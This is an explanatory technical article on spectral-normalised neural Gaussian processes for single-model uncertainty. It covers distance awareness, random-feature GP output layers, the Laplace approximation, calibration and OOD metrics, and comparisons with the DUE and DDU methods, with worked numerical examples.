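# Spectral-normalised Gaussian processes for single-model uncertainty, and why their bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to meet in transformers

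## What single-model uncertainty is and why distance from the training data matters

A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a neural network classifier with two modifications that make its predictions less certain as an input moves away from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues at Google Research introduced the method in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), and Liu, Padhy and colleagues gave a longer account with more experiments in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). SNGP is a single-model method because it estimates uncertainty from one forward pass (one run of the input through the layers) of one network, without an ensemble or repeated sampling. The first modification replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability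 distribution over functions whose predictions come with a variance. The second constrains the hidden layers so that the features reflect the distances between inputs. This constraint relies on a bi-Lipschitz condition, which residual networks can meet in principle but the attention layers of standard transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot.

Deployed classifiers receive many inputs that their training data did not cover. Users can ask a weather chatbot about anything. In bacterial genomics, according to Liu and colleagues, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the sequences in real samples can come from classes that nobody has studied. A classifier trained on ten known classes will assign each of these sequences to one of the ten, and users will have no reason to discard those answers unless the classifier reports high uncertainty.

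### Why ordinary confidence ignores distance

The output layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}},$$

and the largest of these serves as the network's confidence. A standard (dense) output layer computes each logit as an inner product $h(x)^\top \beta_k$ between the feature vector $h(x)$, which the hidden layers produce, and a learned weight vector $\beta_k$ for the class. With two classes, the probabilities then depend only on $(\beta_1 - \beta_2)^\top h(x)$. This quantity is zero on the decision boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

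For example, suppose $\beta_1 - \beta_2 = (2, 0)$ and the training features of the first class cluster around $(1, 0)$. At the cluster, the logit gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At $(5, 0)$, where there are no training data, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. At $(1, 100)$, a hundred units from the cluster, the confidence is again 0.88 because that point is as far from the decision boundary as the cluster is.

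For networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(0, t)$, this behaviour has been proved. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts on each as an affine function $Vx + a$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a ray from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There the logits at $\alpha x$ are $\alpha V x + a$, so the gaps between them grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and for almost every direction the probability of a single class tends to 1. The proof requires only that $V$ have no two identical rows, which is almost always true of a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, a common remedy for overconfidence, only makes the probability approach 1 further from the origin.

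The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary image classifiers still have some of the problem. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to give uniform predictions on noise images, confidence fell both on the noise and on unrelated image collections. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a different remedy for the unbounded case. It adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the data.

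Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from the data, every term approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and so do the class probabilities. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, the bound that Hein and colleagues derived puts every probability within 0.01 of 0.1 once the nearest training point is about 2.2 units away. SNGP uses this kind of dependence on distance in its output layer.

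The two-moons problem, a standard toy data set, shows this contrast. Its points form two crescents in the plane, one per class, with a curved boundary between them. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 12 residual layers on 500 points from each crescent and coloured the plane by the uncertainty $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the confidence. They also plotted a third cluster that was not in the training data. Networks with dense output layers were uncertain only in a band along the decision boundary, and were confident on the third cluster. A Gaussian process fitted directly to the coordinates was confident on the crescents and uncertain away from them.

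### Calibration and out-of-distribution detection

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence turn out correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

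$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins. The result is sensitive to the binning, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. A more basic defect is that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero if it ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. Good calibration on ordinary test data also gives little assurance about unfamiliar data, where a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong.

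Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests that second situation. The evaluator mixes inputs from the training distribution with inputs from elsewhere and checks whether the uncertainty score separates them. The default score is one minus the confidence. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Doubling every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order, so a method can improve one of the two measures without improving the other.

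The difficulty of the test depends on the OOD inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, pictures of house numbers are a "far" OOD set, while CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, is a "near" one. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors based on the distance between features handle far inputs easily but are less effective on near ones. This limitation applies to any distance-based method, including SNGP.

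### Ensembles, dropout and their cost

The best-established way to improve on a single network's confidence estimates is to train several networks. A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained independently from different random weights. The user averages their predictions, and disagreement among the members spreads the average over several classes. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, although the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. They attribute the advantage to separately initialised networks settling on distinct solutions, which agree on the training data and can differ elsewhere. Ensembles commonly have five members, with diminishing returns beyond that. Five members require five times as much memory as one network, and five times as much computation for both training and inference.

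Monte Carlo dropout draws several predictions from one trained network. Dropout, originally a way to reduce overfitting, sets a random fraction of the hidden units to zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, running the same input through the network $S$ times and using the variation among the outputs to measure uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every prediction requires $S$ passes. The networks that dropout produces also resemble one another closely, so the method tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

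Neither ensembling nor dropout changes the output layer that causes overconfidence far from the data. Along a ray where every member of a ReLU ensemble tends to confidence 1, the ensemble does too, unless the members pick different classes. In the two-moons experiment, Liu and colleagues found low uncertainty far from the data both with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten dropout samples. They present SNGP as a complement to ensembles, which can be built from SNGP networks, and as a substitute where several passes require too much computation, such as real-time prediction on a device. The uncertainty library *probly* (2026) still includes SNGP among its single-pass methods.

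### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues derived the need for distance from a game between the model's designer and an opponent called nature. Divide the input space into the training domain $\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}}$ and everything outside it. The training data carry information about labels inside the domain and none about labels outside. The designer chooses a predictive distribution $p(y \mid x)$ for every input, and nature then chooses the true label distribution $p^*$ outside the domain without any restriction. The designer seeks the lowest worst-case loss,

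$$\inf_{p}\; \sup_{p^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[s(p, p^* \mid x)\bigr].$$

The loss $s$ has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, which is minimised only when $p$ equals the true distribution. ECE is not strictly proper, because a predictor that always outputs the class frequencies also minimises it. Two strictly proper rules are the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class) and the Brier score (the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest).

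At a point outside the domain, the log loss and the Brier loss are both highest when the true class is the one with the smallest of the $K$ predicted probabilities, $p_{\min}$. The log loss is then $-\log p_{\min}$. Since the probabilities sum to one, $p_{\min}$ is at most $1/K$, so this loss is at least $\log K$, and only the uniform prediction attains that minimum. The worst-case Brier loss is $1 - 2p_{\min} + \sum_k p_k^2$. The uniform prediction minimises this too, at $1 - 1/K$, because it makes $p_{\min}$ as large as possible and the sum of squares as small as possible. With ten classes, the uniform prediction has a log loss of 2.30 and a Brier loss of 0.90 whichever class is true. A prediction that puts 0.99 on one class and spreads the rest evenly can have losses of 6.80 and 1.98. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family, the Bregman scores, using a theorem that the maximum-entropy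 distribution is minimax optimal.

Inside the domain the designer keeps what the model has learned, and the complete solution is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, x \in \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}})\, p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}}) + \tfrac{1}{K}\, p^*(x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}}).$$

If there are ten classes, the learned probability of one class is 0.9, and the input has an even chance of belonging to the domain, the best prediction for that class is $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50$. To produce this number, a model needs an estimate, explicit or implicit, of the chance that the input belongs to the domain.

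That much is proved, but using distance to judge domain membership requires a further modelling assumption, that an input is less likely to belong to the domain the farther it is from the training examples under a suitable metric. This assumption is reasonable but can fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on features or logits identify inputs with atypical features or unconfident predictions, and that neither property means an input comes from a different distribution. For example, an unusual photograph of a truck may lie far from the training images even though it belongs to the domain, and a vehicle of an unknown type may lie close to them.

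The game's solution also assumes that the true label outside the domain is always the one most at odds with the prediction, and that all the classes differ in meaning. Most real data are less adversarial. Liu and colleagues give the example of a cancer prognosis model applied to a different type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment, but they concede that OOD classes are often related to known ones. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 is shown a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, favouring "truck" is more sensible than spreading the probability over ten classes, and their analysis excludes such cases. They also grant that distance from the decision boundary is the right quantity when test data come from the training distribution and the aim is to find ambiguous examples. The case for using distance from the data is therefore strongest where the inputs may shift and a confident mistake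 is harmful.

Their definition of distance awareness makes the target precise. A predictive distribution is distance aware if some summary of its uncertainty $u(x)$, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}})\bigr),$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $d$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training examples. The metric should reflect meaningful differences, so for sentences it would compare meanings and not count edits.

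Average distance is an awkward choice if taken literally. Suppose half the training data is at $-10$ on a line and half at $+10$. The 2020 definition averages squared distances, which gives 100 at the empty midpoint and 200 at either cluster, so uncertainty would have to be higher on the data than in the gap. The 2022 definition averages plain distances, which gives 10 in all three places. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which both papers use as the ideal example, does better than either formula because its variance is low near any training point and close to its maximum in the gap. Distance awareness makes most sense when read more loosely, as uncertainty that rises with distance from the nearest training examples.

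### Feature map and output layer

A deep classifier computes $g(h(x))$, where the feature map $h$ consists of the hidden layers and the output layer $g$ turns features into logits. The feature map is often a residual network or a transformer. A residual network is a stack of blocks that each output $x + f(x)$, where $x$ is the block's input and $f$ is a learned correction. In image classifiers, $f$ usually consists of convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the picture. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, with one vector for each. It also adds corrections to its input, alternating between attention layers and small feedforward networks. An attention layer gives every token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights from a softmax over products of learned "queries" and "keys". A feedforward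 network processes each token separately.

To make the whole classifier distance aware, Liu and colleagues impose one condition on each part. The output layer must respond to distance between feature vectors, which a Gaussian process does through its variance. The feature map must preserve distance between inputs up to constant factors, which is called the bi-Lipschitz condition.

An output layer cannot recover distances between inputs that the feature map has discarded. Suppose the label depends only on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input. The map $h(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ then allows perfect accuracy, but it sends the distant input $(1, 100)$ to the same feature as the training point $(1, 0)$, so any output layer, Gaussian process or not, gives the same output for both. Mapping clearly different inputs to nearly the same feature vector is called feature collapse. Liu and colleagues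 argue that ordinary training encourages it, because driving the training loss towards zero stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the labels and leaves the features insensitive to other changes in the input.

In the two-moons experiment, a network with a Gaussian-process output layer and unconstrained hidden layers still produced uncertainty that followed the decision boundary. Adding spectral normalisation, which limits how far each hidden layer can stretch distances, brought the network's uncertainty close to that of the Gaussian process fitted to the raw coordinates. Two-dimensional data is an easy case, because straight-line distance in the plane is already meaningful. For photographs, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that only a few feature dimensions help to tell OOD inputs apart, and that a model that has seen no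 OOD data typically cannot infer which ones they are.

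## The Gaussian-process output layer

SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process (GP) that takes feature vectors as input. A GP treats the unknown function from features to a logit as random. Before any labels arrive, it gives the function's values at any set of feature vectors a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and a kernel sets the covariance of each pair. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

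$$k(h, h') = \sigma^2 e^{-\|h - h'\|^2/2},$$

where the amplitude $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the function at any single point. At neighbouring feature vectors the function values have a covariance close to $\sigma^2$, so they nearly agree. A few units apart they are almost independent.

### How the variance depends on distance

Labels narrow this distribution. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the $N$ training features, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new feature vector $h_*$ and each of them. If every label is the function value plus normal noise with variance $s^2$, the prediction at $h_*$ has mean and variance

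$$m(h_*) = k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(h_*) = \sigma^2 - k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The subtracted term is how much the training data reduce the variance. As $h_*$ moves away from all the training features, every entry of $k_*$ approaches zero, so the variance approaches its upper bound $\sigma^2$ and the mean approaches zero.

With a single training feature at 0, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.1$, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.1$. If the label is 4.4, the mean is $4e^{-d^2/2}$.

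| Distance from the training feature | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The variance flattens within about two units of distance from the training data, although Liu and colleagues describe it as proportional to that distance.

### Why exact inference fails at scale

The formulas require inverting an $N \times N$ matrix, and the number of operations this takes grows with $N^3$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and occupies 10 gigabytes in single precision, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. The hidden layers also change at every training step, so training would require a new matrix each time.

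In classification, the posterior also has no closed form, because the normal prior is multiplied by a sigmoid or softmax of the function value for each label, rather than by a normal density. Variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate the posterior, but they complicate training. Liu and colleagues wanted a practical baseline that would leave ordinary training almost unchanged, even if it was not the most faithful approximation to a GP. They combined two established techniques, using random features to remove the large matrix and the Laplace approximation to handle the likelihood.

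### Random cosine features

The layer multiplies the feature vector by a random matrix $W$, adds a random vector $b$ and takes cosines:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b).$$

The entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. $W$ and $b$ stay fixed after initialisation. The number of random features, $D$, is usually 1,024.

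Inner products of these vectors approximate the RBF kernel. Let $w$ be one row of $W$ and $\beta_0$ the matching entry of $b$. The identity $2\cos A \cos B = \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)$ gives

$$2\cos(w^\top h + \beta_0)\cos(w^\top h' + \beta_0) = \cos\bigl(w^\top(h-h')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(w^\top(h+h') + 2\beta_0\bigr).$$

The last term averages to zero over the random phase $\beta_0$. The remaining cosine averages to $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$ over normally distributed $w$, by a standard property of the normal distribution. The inner product $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ is therefore an average of $D$ random terms, each with expected value $k(h,h')$.

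The logit is now $g(h) = \phi(h)^\top\beta$, where the weights $\beta$ are trainable and have a normal prior. Given the features, this is an ordinary Bayesian linear model with $D$ weights. The matrix to invert is $D \times D$ instead of $N \times N$, so it has about a million entries regardless of the training set's size.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over $\beta$ with a normal distribution centred at its peak $\hat\beta$, and sets the spread from the curvature there. For two classes, with $p_i$ the predicted probability of class 1 for example $i$ and $\phi_i$ its random features, training minimises

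$$J(\beta) = -\sum_i \bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\beta\|^2.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the precision (inverse variance) of the prior. The gradient is $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\phi_i + \tau\beta$. Since the derivative of a sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, differentiating once more gives the precision matrix of the approximate posterior,

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

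The variance of a test input's logit is $v(h_*) = \phi(h_*)^\top\hat\Sigma\,\phi(h_*)$. Computing the precision matrix takes one pass through the training data, so SNGP sums it batch by batch during the last epoch. The hidden layers should in principle stay fixed during that epoch, because the formula assumes fixed features. Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train these layers made no significant difference, probably because they barely change by then.

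This form of the variance gives the same result as the kernel formula. With normal noise, the weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ becomes $1/s^2$, which is 10 in the example above. The precision is $1 + 10 = 11$ along the direction of the single training vector $\phi_0$ and 1 in every other direction. A test feature at distance 0.5 has a squared component of 0.779 along $\phi_0$ and 0.221 in the other directions, so its variance is $0.779/11 + 0.221 = 0.29$, which matches the table.

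In classification, however, a training example that the model classifies confidently reduces the variance very little. An example with $p = 0.982$ has a weight of 0.018, so it takes about 566 such examples at the same place to reach a total weight of 10, compared with 40 examples at $p = 0.5$. With $\tau = 1$, 5,000 images with nearly the same features lower the variance there to 0.02 if $p = 0.99$. If the network continues to train until $p = 0.9999$, their total weight drops to 0.5 and the variance rises to 0.67, although the data have not changed. A heavily overfitted classifier can therefore have high variance on its own training set.

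The mean also behaves like a GP's if $\tau$ is positive. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\hat\beta = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\phi_i$, so the logit at $h_*$ is a weighted sum of kernel values and decays as those values do. The 2020 experiments by Liu and colleagues did not meet this condition because the penalty on $\|\beta\|^2$ was zero, so the prior entered only through the precision matrix.

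### Many classes

With $K$ classes, the full precision matrix has $KD$ rows. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, that is about a million rows and $10^{12}$ entries. Ignoring the interactions between classes leaves one $D \times D$ matrix per class, with weights $p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})$. These matrices still take about 4 gigabytes for ImageNet.

In the 2022 experiments, all classes therefore share a single matrix whose weights are $p_i^*(1-p_i^*)$, where $p_i^*$ is the largest class probability for example $i$. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on the covariances of the separate classes, although Liu and colleagues call it an upper bound. The largest probability always gives the largest weight, which means the highest precision and the lowest variance. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the class weights are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, and the shared matrix uses 0.24.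 It therefore understates the uncertainty of the less likely classes, though tuning the amplitude can compensate for a general understatement.

### From variance to confidence

To turn an uncertain logit into a probability, the model has to average the sigmoid or softmax over the logit's normal distribution. One way is to draw samples. The 2020 experiments used ten, which requires little computation because sampling repeats only the last step and not the pass through the network. The 2022 experiments used the mean-field formula instead:

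$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

The constant $\pi/8$ in the mean-field formula comes from replacing the sigmoid with a normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, whose average over a normal distribution has a closed form. The scaled function $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ has the same slope at zero as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$. Averaging it over a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$ gives $\Phi$ evaluated at $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m$ divided by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, and the mean-field formula divides the sigmoid's argument by the same factor. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the mean-field formula performed similarly.

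With a shared variance, the formula divides all of an input's logits by the same number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. This resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the amplitude. A two-class logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982 without correction. If the logit stays at 4 far from the data, a variance of 1 lowers the confidence only to 0.967, and a variance of 25 lowers it to 0.771, which is still well above 0.5. In an exact GP, the mean falls as well. At distance 3 in the table, the mean is 0.04 and the variance is 1, which gives a confidence of 0.51. Most of the GP's drop in confidence far from the data therefore comes from the decay of the mean, and a layer with only the variance correction would remain quite confident.

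The amplitude can also change which of two inputs has the lower confidence. Liu and colleagues report that it had little effect on OOD detection and suggest that multiplying every variance by a constant leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. This is true of a ranking by variance, but not always of a ranking by confidence, which also depends on the logit. For example, an input with logit 4 and variance 1 has a confidence of 0.967, and one with logit 3 and variance 0.29 has a confidence of 0.945. Multiplying both variances by 25 lowers the confidences to 0.77 and 0.82, which reverses their order.

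Confidence is not the only score available. On two-dimensional toy data, Liu and colleagues compared maps of the logit variance with maps based on the predicted probability. The probability maps followed the decision boundary more closely, which suggested to them that the variance might be the better measure. For their 2020 image experiments they used a third score, the Dempster–Shafer metric

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}.$$

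This score uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. With ten classes, one logit at 4 and the rest at 0, the score is 0.14. When all the logits have decayed to 0, the score is 0.5.

### Training, prediction and cost

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $W$ and $b$ and keep them fixed.
2. For each batch, update the hidden layers and $\beta$ by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, then apply spectral normalisation.
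3. During the last epoch, also add each batch's contribution to the precision matrix.
4. Invert the precision matrix once.

For a new input $x$, the model computes $h(x)$ in one forward pass and then the features $\phi = \phi(h(x))$. It uses these features to compute the logits $\phi^\top\hat\beta_k$ and the variance $\phi^\top\hat\Sigma\phi$, then combines the logits and variance using either the mean-field formula or sampling.

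Each logit takes about $D$ multiplications, and the variance takes about $D^2$, which is roughly a million with the usual settings. A large network's hidden layers take far more. In the 2020 timings, a wide residual network took 3.91 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image with a dense output layer, 5.58 with the GP layer and 6.25 with the full method, compared with 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. With BERT, a transformer for text, the time per sentence rose from 10.42 to 17.36 milliseconds. Some of that increase may not come from the GP layer, because BERT with spectral normalisation and a dense output layer also took 17.36.

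### Usual settings

The output layer usually has 1,024 random features, or 2,048 with BERT. Liu and colleagues found that 512 to 2,048 were enough in most cases. They set the length-scale, which determines how quickly the kernel decays, to 2.0. Results were not very sensitive to this value, probably because the hidden layers can adapt to the kernel during training.

The length-scale implied by this 2.0 depends on the kernel formula. The usual RBF kernel is $e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where $\ell$ is the length-scale. The 2020 paper uses $e^{-d^2/(2l)}$, so $l = 2$ corresponds to $\ell = \sqrt{2}$. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, gives $e^{-d^2/l}$, which would make $\ell = 1$. At a distance of 2, the kernel value is 0.37 under the 2020 formula and 0.14 under the documented one.

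The amplitude needs tuning for each task. Liu and colleagues choose it by minimising the log score on a small held-out sample from the training distribution. They avoid the training set because an overfitted network would give a misleading estimate of the variance there. They selected 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100, 1 for ImageNet, 0.1 for a set of requests to a digital assistant, and 0.001 for bacterial DNA. Because the held-out sample is in-distribution, this procedure calibrates predictions for inputs like the training data but does not check whether confidence is suitably low far from that data.

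These values are hard to compare between tasks because the amplitude also compensates for the way the precision matrix was computed. For CIFAR and the DNA data, Liu and colleagues used the exact sum. For larger tasks such as ImageNet, they used a moving average,

$$\hat\Sigma_t^{-1} = 0.999\,\hat\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1} + 0.001\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} p_i(1-p_i)\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

starting from $0.001\,I$. A test in the reference code, available on Code Climate, multiplies the moving average by the number of examples before comparing it with the exact sum. The moving average thus estimates the contribution of a single example, and the variances it implies are much larger. Under the published update, the starting term also shrinks with every batch, to 37 per cent of its initial size after 1,000 batches. In directions that the data do not cover, the variance therefore rises as the computation goes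 on.

### Normalising the layer's input

The theory applies the kernel to distances between feature vectors, but the implementation can change those distances first. The TensorFlow code on Code Climate and a port of the layer in AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.model.utils.random_features* both have an option to apply layer normalisation to the features before the random cosines. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned rescaling. The reference code's test against an exact GP turns this option off, but Liu and colleagues always used layer normalisation in their 2020 experiments. For the image networks, they also used a random projection to 128 dimensions.

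Layer normalisation does not preserve distance. The vectors $(1,2,3)$ and $(10,20,30)$ are 33.7 units apart, yet both become $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. If the first is a training feature, the GP gives the second the same low predictive variance. Layer normalisation can also move nearby vectors far apart. The vectors $(1.00, 1.01, 1.02)$ and $(1.02, 1.01, 1.00)$ are 0.03 apart before normalisation and 3.5 apart after it.

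Before the learned rescaling, every normalised vector of 128 coordinates has length $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle. An angle of about 15 degrees corresponds to a distance of 3, where the variance in the table is at its maximum. The layer therefore compares the pattern of the features and ignores their overall size. This may be a sensible measure of familiarity, but a guarantee about distances in the hidden layers no longer carries over to the GP's variance. Liu and colleagues report that the normalisation and the projection both had little effect on performance in later ablations.

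### Where the layer falls short

The 2022 paper's proof that SNGP's predictions become uniform far from the data assumes a kernel that decays to zero. The random-feature approximation does not quite decay to zero, because at large distances the inner product of two cosine feature vectors fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2/\sqrt{D}$. This is about 0.03 for $D = 1{,}024$ features and unit amplitude. The reference code tests the approximation with 10,240 features, which reduces the error to about 0.01.

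Cosines also repeat, so a sum of many cosines with different frequencies can partly return to its starting values, and the variance may dip in places without any data. Liu and colleagues show such ripples in a one-dimensional regression with two clusters of training points. The random-feature GP otherwise follows the exact GP closely there, with low variance at the clusters and high variance between and beyond them. In their preliminary experiments, more accurate random features did not meaningfully improve performance on the main tasks.

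Large training sets can cause a less visible error, in which the approximation understates the variance far from the data. An exact GP has unlimited directions in which new inputs can differ from old ones, but the approximation has only $D$. Suppose $D = 1{,}024$, $\sigma^2 = \tau = 1$, and 50,000 training images have an average weight of 0.1. Their weights add up to 5,000, or about 4.9 per direction. If the training features cover the directions evenly, an input far from all the data has a variance of about $1/(1 + 4.9) = 0.17$, whereas the exact GP would give 1. Features that form a few tight clusters avoid this problem because they leave most directions uncovered.

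Even an exact GP's variance saturates. In the example, the variance is 0.9999 at distance 3 and 1.0000 at distance 10, so it cannot usefully rank inputs that are all far away. This hardly matters for deciding whether to reject an input, but it matters more if ordinary test inputs are also several length-scales from the nearest training example, because their variance will also be near the maximum.

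The variance measures only uncertainty about the output weights. The Laplace approximation becomes exact as the amount of data grows, but only for a linear model with fixed features, and SNGP learns its features from the same labels it uses to fit the output weights. Another training run could produce different hidden layers, which is one reason to combine SNGP with ensembles.

A better approximation to the GP would not help with feature collapse. If the hidden layers map an unfamiliar input to the training feature in the example, its variance is 0.09, the same as for the training input.

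### The output layers of DUE and DDU

Two related methods keep the spectrally normalised hidden layers and replace SNGP's output layer. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. It summarises the training data with a small set of learned "inducing points" in feature space, as few as ten for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Let $K_Z$ be the kernel matrix of these points, and $k_Z$ the kernel values between them and a new feature vector. DUE learns a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, for the function values at the inducing points. With a zero prior mean, the prediction has mean and variance

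$$m = k_Z^\top K_Z^{-1}\mu, \qquad v = \sigma^2 - k_Z^\top K_Z^{-1}(K_Z - S)K_Z^{-1}k_Z.$$

Training fits the hidden layers, the inducing points, $\mu$ and $S$ together. The objective rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises departure from the GP prior.

DUE evaluates the RBF kernel directly, so the variance reaches its ceiling without ripples far from the inducing points. However, the variance depends on where those points lie, and it can be high in an area that has training data but no inducing point nearby. In the one-dimensional regression by Liu and colleagues, an inducing-point GP predicted negative values away from the data instead of returning to zero. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that random features are better, and add that newer versions of the method may fix it. They also think such layers require too much computation for tasks with as many classes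 as ImageNet.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proposed in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2021), has no GP. The network trains with an ordinary softmax layer. Afterwards, one pass through the training data supplies a mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ for the features of each class, and the density of a new feature vector is

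$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, N(h; \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the proportion of training examples in class $c$. A low density marks an unfamiliar input, while the entropy of the softmax indicates ambiguity between known classes.

This density does not saturate. For a single normal distribution with unit variance, the log density falls by 4.5 between the centre and distance 3, and by 50 between the centre and distance 10. However, DDU assumes that each class forms one ellipsoidal cluster. If half of a class lies at $-10$ and half at $+10$, the fitted normal distribution peaks at 0, where there are no data, while a GP would be close to its maximum variance there. The covariances can also be hard to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a standard wide residual network has 640 features, so each covariance matrix is singular without regularisation. DDU also leaves the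 softmax probabilities unchanged, so a system that uses only those probabilities gains nothing from the density, whereas SNGP's variance changes the reported confidence directly.

The output layer also affects the features the network learns. Liu and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, a density-like score that uses one covariance matrix for all classes, on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Its AUROC was 0.891 on the features of an ordinary network but 0.742 on those of SNGP. They suggest that networks with a GP layer retain more information about image backgrounds, which makes this score less accurate. Subtracting the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data raised the AUROC on SNGP's features to 0.899. The experiment does not test DDU directly, because DDU uses a separate covariance for each class, but it shows that a density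 score can fail on features that work well with a GP.

In their qualitative comparison, Gillis and Trappenberg place DUE and DDU in the top tier of single-pass methods for OOD detection.

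## Spectral normalisation and the bi-Lipschitz condition

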